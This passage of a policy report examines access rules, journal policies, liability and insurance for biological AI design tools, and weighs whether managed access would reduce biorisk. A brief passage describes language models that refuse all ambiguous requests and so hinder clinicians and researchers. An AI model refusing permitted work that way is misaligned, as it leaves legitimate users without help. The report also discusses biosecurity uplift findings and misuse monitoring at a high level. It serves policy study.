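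Limited work on this has begun. The funder that also develops models was writing its own license and training materials, which it hoped to share. IBBIS has its own user agreement for the material from Microsoft's study. Neither is a common standard, and Carter and Butchello found no standard license for biological AI tools in January 2026.

Training would address a different obstacle, which is that some developers don't know what to do. NTI asks users of higher-risk tools to take a course only "if available," which suggests that little training material exists. Developers need training too, especially in rating their own tools, and RAND's planned calculator could help them practice. Courses are cheap to copy once written, so one funder could supply the whole field. Training would not help developers who already know what to do but can't afford to do it.

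### Journals that accept restricted release

Journals may have more influence over academic developers than anyone except funders, because researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. One participant in NTI's project suggested that journals create or support managed access platforms for the tools and data they publish. The group with the epidemic model also thought a shared platform could work if its organizers developed it with journals and made the process systematic.

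*Science* accepted restricted data and code for the study by Microsoft and its partners, but a university team can't count on the same exception. Journals therefore need a written policy on when authors may restrict a tool, what reviewers must be able to examine, and who will handle requests after publication. The policy should also require authors to justify any restriction, because companies could otherwise use biosecurity as an excuse to keep commercially valuable code secret.

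NTI reports that its earlier biosecurity initiative, launched in 2018, obtained commitments from scientific publishers to screen findings with heightened dual-use risk before releasing them. Screening identifies risky papers, but developers of a risky tool still need an acceptable alternative to posting everything. If only one journal offered that alternative, developers could avoid the extra work by submitting elsewhere, so several leading journals would do better to adopt the policy together.

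Universities would have to make the corresponding change in promotion decisions, and there is little sign that they have begun. Promotion committees could start by counting a documented managed release as equivalent to open-source software.

### Legal responsibility and insurance

The remedies discussed so far make managed access cheaper or more rewarding, whereas legal liability would deter careless release by making it more expensive. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published in October 2026, explains that people who may have to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, and that insurers can encourage precautions through prices and conditions of coverage.

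Courts are already dealing with claims about chatbots, including a lawsuit alleging that one contributed to a teenager's death, which Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Those claims concern conversations between a known user and a company's product. With a biological AI tool, different companies might supply the model, the DNA and the laboratory. NTI points out that the developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose and the laboratory controls the experiment, so it is hard to say who was best placed to prevent the harm. If the developer had posted the weights openly, investigators might be unable to tell who had used them.

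The release of an infectious agent could also keep causing harm in several countries long after the original mistake. NTI asks which country's courts would hear the case and whose insurance would pay. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) finds that liability for cross-border AI harms remains poorly developed in both theory and institutions.

One response is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, describes this as legal scholars' mainstream answer to the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside an AI system, but argues that the theory is biased toward that conclusion. Strict liability concerns commercial distributors, but a university laboratory that gives away a protein model earns nothing from it and could never cover the damage from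 a serious outbreak.

Liability could even discourage managed access. The foundation and the vaccine collaboration both listed legal exposure among their concerns. A host that vets users creates records of whom it approved, which a victim's lawyers could use against it, whereas a developer who posts the weights anonymously has no such records. Lawmakers could avoid penalizing the more careful developer by treating well-documented user checks as evidence of reasonable care. The Belfer Center follows similar reasoning in proposing some liability protection for organizations that arrange audits and testing.

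Insurance has worked as private regulation before, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives American fire codes as an example. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association and another private body write model codes, which state and local governments almost always adopt because insurers reinforce them through premiums. An insurer could similarly charge a company less for following NTI's access rules.

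But fire insurers could base their prices on many past fires, while there are no known cases of harm from misused biological AI tools. CSIS also warns that insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Universities usually arrange insurance for the whole institution, so a discount might never reach the laboratory that made the decision.

NTI had already planned a working group on insurance incentives for biological risks in 2019. Its October article calls for biosecurity specialists, insurers and lawyers to examine the problem together, so this remedy is still under discussion for biological AI tools. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has already embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, with disputes ahead over who would pay. Companies that sell access to biological AI tools would probably feel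 any resulting pressure first, because they have customers, contracts and money to lose.

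## Would following the guidance reduce the risk?

Following the guidance would probably reduce the risk somewhat, mainly by limiting who can use powerful tools that developers haven't released yet. Nobody has measured the effect, though, and there are four reasons to doubt it would be large: capable tools are already open, restricted tools may have open substitutes, the difficulty of laboratory work may stop more attackers than a lack of designs does, and the developers who matter most may ignore voluntary advice.

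### Capable tools are already open

Eight of the 13 tools rated Red in the Global Risk Index are fully open source, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Whatever risk those eight tools pose would remain even if every developer adopted NTI's framework.

How much following the guidance matters depends on how dangerous today's tools are compared with future ones. In August 2026, *Science* published an experiment in which researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Scientific American reported that these viruses were more than 90% similar to certain existing ones, and that the model hadn't been trained on viruses that could infect plants or animals. Guerra (2026) writes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that AI models can't yet design viruses that infect humans. Guerra, the lead author of RAND's August report on defenses against AI-enabled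 biological attacks, also told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." If that is right, developers still have time to manage access to the tools that would pose the greatest risk.

Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the tools can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. He agrees that they can't invent new viruses from scratch. If he is right, some of the risk is already beyond the control of any access rule, and the guidance can only keep it from growing.

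Whether following the guidance would reduce the risk depends on what the next dangerous capability requires. If it requires something scarce, such as new laboratory data, a developer can restrict access to the model from the start and other teams will struggle to copy it. If better methods and public sequences are enough, another team could build an equivalent model and post it online.

### Restricted tools may have open substitutes

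Outsiders have rebuilt a leading tool before, as OpenFold's developers did with AlphaFold2. When a similar open tool exists, restricting access to another one mostly inconveniences honest users, because anyone with something to hide will choose the tool they can use anonymously.

This is a good reason to compare a new tool with the best open one before restricting it. CEPI's form requires this comparison but NTI's framework doesn't, so a developer who followed the framework exactly could spend money vetting users of a tool that is no more capable than those the users can already download.

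When the restricted tool is clearly better than the alternatives, a substitute may take months or years to appear. This delay only postpones the problem unless somebody uses the time to prepare, as Microsoft and its partners did by working on a fix for DNA screening software before they published their study of redesigned toxins.

Managed access can also reveal misuse. Carter and Butchello describe it as a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. Some evidence from language models suggests that such oversight finds suspicious users. Kaelber cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases of people who hid which country they were in while seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic could find these cases because it runs the model on its own systems.

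The five detected cases don't show how many others Anthropic missed, and no host of a biological AI tool appears to have published a similar account. Oversight also covers only people who choose the monitored tool. It will work best for tools so good that even someone with bad intentions would risk using them rather than settle for an open alternative.

### AI agents that operate the tools

The Frontier Model Forum warned in its July 2026 brief that AI agents may weaken controls that rely on restricting access to individual tools or datasets. The Forum also described two broader risks. Agents could let people use advanced tools without the expertise normally required, and they could help experts achieve more than they could alone.

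The evidence for the first risk is more developed. The brief cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level, but these don't show that a beginner could use the results in a laboratory. The rest of the evidence is mostly expert judgment from the Forum's member companies and other specialists, and the Forum calls its list of concerns preliminary.

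Because safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, the Forum recommends also adding safeguards to the general-purpose models, the software that turns them into agents, and the systems that everything runs on. For riskier work, these could include extra authorization, activity logs and human review. The company running an agent can see how it uses several tools in succession, while the host of one tool sees only how that tool is used.

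This would move some of the work from university laboratories to a few large companies, which can afford it more easily. It would help much less when someone runs an agent built on an open-weight model, since no company would be monitoring it. The guidance for tool developers predates most of this advice, and under NTI's access rules the main check is still on the person requesting a tool.

### Laboratory work may be the harder barrier

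The best-known skeptical review is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which researchers from Stanford, MIT, the AI developer Cohere and other organizations published in 2024. It examined the claims that language models help people plan biological attacks and that biological AI tools help them make something harmful.

The review found four studies on the first claim. RAND ran the most careful one that an outside group had published at the time. It divided 45 people into teams that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts scored the teams' plans. The teams with the language model did not score significantly better. OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit in a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. The only study to suggest that language models would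 make dangerous agents widely accessible had no comparison group.

There was much less to review on the second claim. The researchers found no known case in which misuse of a biological AI tool had caused harm, and no study that traced the tools' effect through to a physical result. They argued that the tools still fell short in unexpected ways, even on their core tasks, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skills. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat," but said dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

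That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but the evidence was thin. A study of 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and a high score for a written plan is weak evidence that anyone could carry it out. Some of the researchers also worked for Cohere and Mistral, two companies that had reason to prefer lighter rules.

The findings on language models soon went out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models were approaching the level it classifies as high risk. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53-fold in its own trials, enough for the company to activate stricter safeguards. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that by October 2026, AI models could outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

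These results weaken the argument that laboratory work is a fixed barrier, since a language model might help with some of the problems that come after the design. But none of them measures the effect of a protein design tool or a genome model. Answering questions about an experiment is also easier than doing one, and troubleshooting tests don't measure manual skill.

Better design tools also reduce laboratory work. Kaelber notes that in 2022 about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a target worked, whereas by 2025 the best tools succeeded about half the time. A drug developer who wanted ten working proteins would have had to test roughly 10,000 designs in 2022 and 20 in 2025. Whole viruses are much harder to design. Guerra notes that the viruses in the *Science* experiment required elite scientists, excellent equipment and hundreds of attempts. She expects the barrier to fall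 if a large share of such designs begin to work.

Kaelber says Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, both AI experts who have worked on synthetic virus design, dismiss the danger, and he thinks their attitude encourages complacency. Kaelber himself takes a middle position. He expects attackers to depend on the biological supply chain for some time, so he would center any defense on the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

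If laboratory skill is the main barrier, design tools are most useful to people who already have it. This is a problem for managed access that its supporters rarely emphasize. A beginner who fails the checks probably couldn't have used the design anyway, while a trained scientist with a laboratory could pass most of them honestly. For that scientist, monitoring and the fear of being caught matter more than proof of identity.

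### Do partial barriers add up?

Supporters of the guidance expect safeguards on tools to work together with synthesis screening, and don't claim that any one measure would stop a determined attacker. Guerra calls screening necessary but insufficient, and says that combining it with limits on access would add obstacles at two critical points between an idea and a weapon.

The second barrier adds more if it stops people the first would miss. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 attempts to misuse a tool, and screening alone would catch 70 of them. Safeguards on the tool stop 40 of the 100 attempts before anyone orders DNA.

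| How the two barriers overlap | Attempts that get past both |
|---|---|
| Screening alone, with no safeguards on the tool | 30 |
| The safeguards stop only attempts that screening would have caught | 30 |
| The safeguards stop 40% of attempts, whether or not screening would have caught them | 18 |
| The safeguards stop all 30 attempts that screening would miss, and 10 others | 0 |

The last row is unrealistic, but it shows what to aim for. A filter that checks designs against the same list of known threats that DNA manufacturers use would mostly duplicate their screening. Lawfare published an argument that access controls and screening are an "understandable but insufficient" response, because software that looks for known pathogens has trouble with proteins unlike anything known. CSIS makes a similar criticism of static lists.

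NTI's check for binder design tools could complement DNA screening better because it doesn't need to recognize the design. Signed design records would also give manufacturers information that a sequence alone doesn't provide. Developers who can add only one safeguard should prefer one that fails in different situations from DNA screening.

### Developers who ignore voluntary guidance

The developers of the AI that designed new bacteria-infecting viruses took precautions, but these were largely voluntary, according to Scientific American, and another team could do similar work without them. Few developers of biological AI tools have documented any safeguards, and those who adopt them voluntarily may be the ones who were already careful.

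When several teams can build equivalent tools, the least cautious team determines how available the capability is. If nine out of ten teams follow the guidance and restrict their tools, but the tenth posts its weights, everyone has access and the risk might hardly change. The usual argument that universal adoption is unnecessary because few tools are high-risk therefore works better for a tool that only one team can build.

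The risk is harder to reduce across national borders. Guerra writes that no system of access controls "will work if it only covers half the globe" and that the United States needs to coordinate with China in particular. Jack Goldsmith, a specialist in AI corporate governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that it is in both countries' interest to manage the risks of open models for biology together, though neither argument shows that an agreement is likely.

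Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues for more than voluntary safeguards, including clear triggers for action before a crisis. A legal duty could apply to developers who would ignore NTI's guidance, and funders' conditions already apply to some of them. Voluntary guidance would still help prepare for regulation, because regulators could start with risk levels and user checks that developers had already tried. However, relying on voluntary guidance alone would be unwise for a tool that several teams are close to building.

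### Where developer guidance fits among RAND's nine defenses

RAND's August 2026 report treats protecting biological tools and datasets as one part of a much larger plan. It sets out nine measures and covers six kinds of attacker, from individuals and small groups with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences research is close to America's. The report addresses only events roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and focuses on preventing a release, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

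The nine measures fall into four classes. Guidance for tool developers contributes to some of these much more than to others:

| What the defenses do | What developers of biological AI tools could contribute |
|---|---|
| Manage access to dangerous information | Managed access to tools and restricted training data |
| Disrupt access to materials | Signed design records that help DNA manufacturers assess orders |
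| Detect signs of misuse | Monitoring of API use |
| Deter attackers | Little, since this depends mainly on public health preparedness and tracing an attack to its source |

RAND found that some attackers are easier to block and others easier to deter. A lone person with little training might fail without information or materials. A state program can obtain both, but it has more to lose if others trace an attack back to it. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Developer guidance is therefore roughly right to focus on individuals and small groups, and it shouldn't be judged by whether it would stop a government.

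The report also recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because a pattern might be visible only when they combine their information. Pooling would make a tool host's logs more useful, since the host might not recognize an odd set of requests as a warning sign until it learned that a DNA manufacturer had received an odd order from the same person. NTI's framework calls for developers to oversee API use but doesn't create a system for sharing what they find. Such a system would add to the privacy problems of monitoring scientists.

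Several of RAND's measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Developers can restrict a new tool much sooner, which is a practical reason to follow the guidance even if better outbreak detection would eventually do more good.

Other expert groups have reached similar conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists, who considered safeguards and access controls on AI models necessary but insufficient. They regarded measures outside the models, such as DNA screening, as the most actionable. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes among its priorities filters for biodesign tools, checks of design records, and better enforcement of existing protections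 for materials and equipment. The agreement lends some support to these conclusions, but the groups relied on much the same small body of evidence.

### Costs to research, and the case for defense

Even restrictions that work can hinder beneficial research and medicine. Guerra, who supports restrictions, accepts that limiting access to data could slow "the science that saves lives." Developers have already seen how caution can go wrong with language models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that a model that refuses all ambiguous requests could hinder clinicians, students and legitimate researchers. Kaelber expects biological AI tools to produce cures before harms, and wants anyone proposing restraint to weigh those benefits.

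Some specialists would put more of the effort into using AI for defense. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the first US guidance for DNA suppliers, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's ability to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. He recalls that the guidance dealt with what customers were ordering and why. Experts made good progress on the first question by listing dangerous sequences, but much less on the second. In hindsight, he would have brought in people who understood logistics and customer-vendor relationships.

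The argument for defense is persuasive about where to spend money. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccines would help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, so they would be worth having even if nobody ever misused a biological AI tool. Restricting access has no such benefit if the misuse never happens.

But defense has limits too. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI speeds up offense more than defense, because protecting people requires physical infrastructure, which improves more slowly than software. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes an August 2025 RAND report that also found biology favored attackers. Detection can also be unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists cites BioWatch, a US program to detect biological agents released in cities, which lost credibility after naturally occurring microbes repeatedly set off false alarms.

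Governments and funders can support both biological defenses and safeguards on AI tools. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics and treatments, as well as model safeguards and DNA screening. The two approaches conflict mainly when a restriction keeps a tool from the people developing those defenses. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving trusted users access for defensive work before opening a tool more widely, which would reduce the conflict if approval were quick.

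Harm can also come from accidents, not only misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will create more opportunities for accidents by increasing the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. An honest scientist who passes every identity check can still make a mistake. Developers could address some of this risk with little extra effort by asking about laboratory safety when they vet users of the riskiest tools.

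### What researchers have measured, and what they could test next

Researchers have measured how several of the relevant safeguards affect models and software. For example, leaving viruses out of a model's training data makes the model worse at tasks involving those viruses, and updated screening software catches more redesigned proteins. But only expert judgment or comparisons with other fields support the claims that user checks would stop attackers, that monitoring would expose them, and that tool safeguards would add much to DNA screening.

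No study can count the attacks that the guidance prevents, because such attacks are too rare. Researchers could still test the steps in the argument, using harmless tasks and invented identities:

- **Value of a restriction.** People with different levels of skill would attempt a safe design task using either the best open tools, a restricted tool with its safeguards, or the same tool without them. If the first and third groups did equally well, restricting the tool would accomplish little.
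- **User checks.** Testers would apply for access with a mixture of genuine and false credentials. The results would show how many impostors the host admitted and how many real scientists it turned away.
- **Monitoring.** A host would add simulated misuse to its ordinary API traffic, then count how many cases its staff found and how many honest users they investigated.
- **Overlap with screening.** Researchers would run the same harmless test designs through a tool's safeguards and a DNA manufacturer's checks, to see whether the two miss the same ones.

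*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommended whole-chain studies, which would be more realistic but slower and more expensive. Slower studies could leave policymakers relying on results from outdated models. Participants in the 2025 roundtable heard that research influencing policy that year had tested models from 2022. The Frontier Model Forum adds that evaluators should test agents and biological tools together. A study that left out agents could already underestimate what a beginner can do.

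The cheapest useful study, which needs no volunteers, would measure how long it takes for an openly available tool to match the performance of each restricted one. If the gap is usually a few months, developers should save managed access for tools built on data that others can't get. A gap of several years would make the case for restricting access much stronger, because it would give DNA manufacturers and public health agencies time to prepare.
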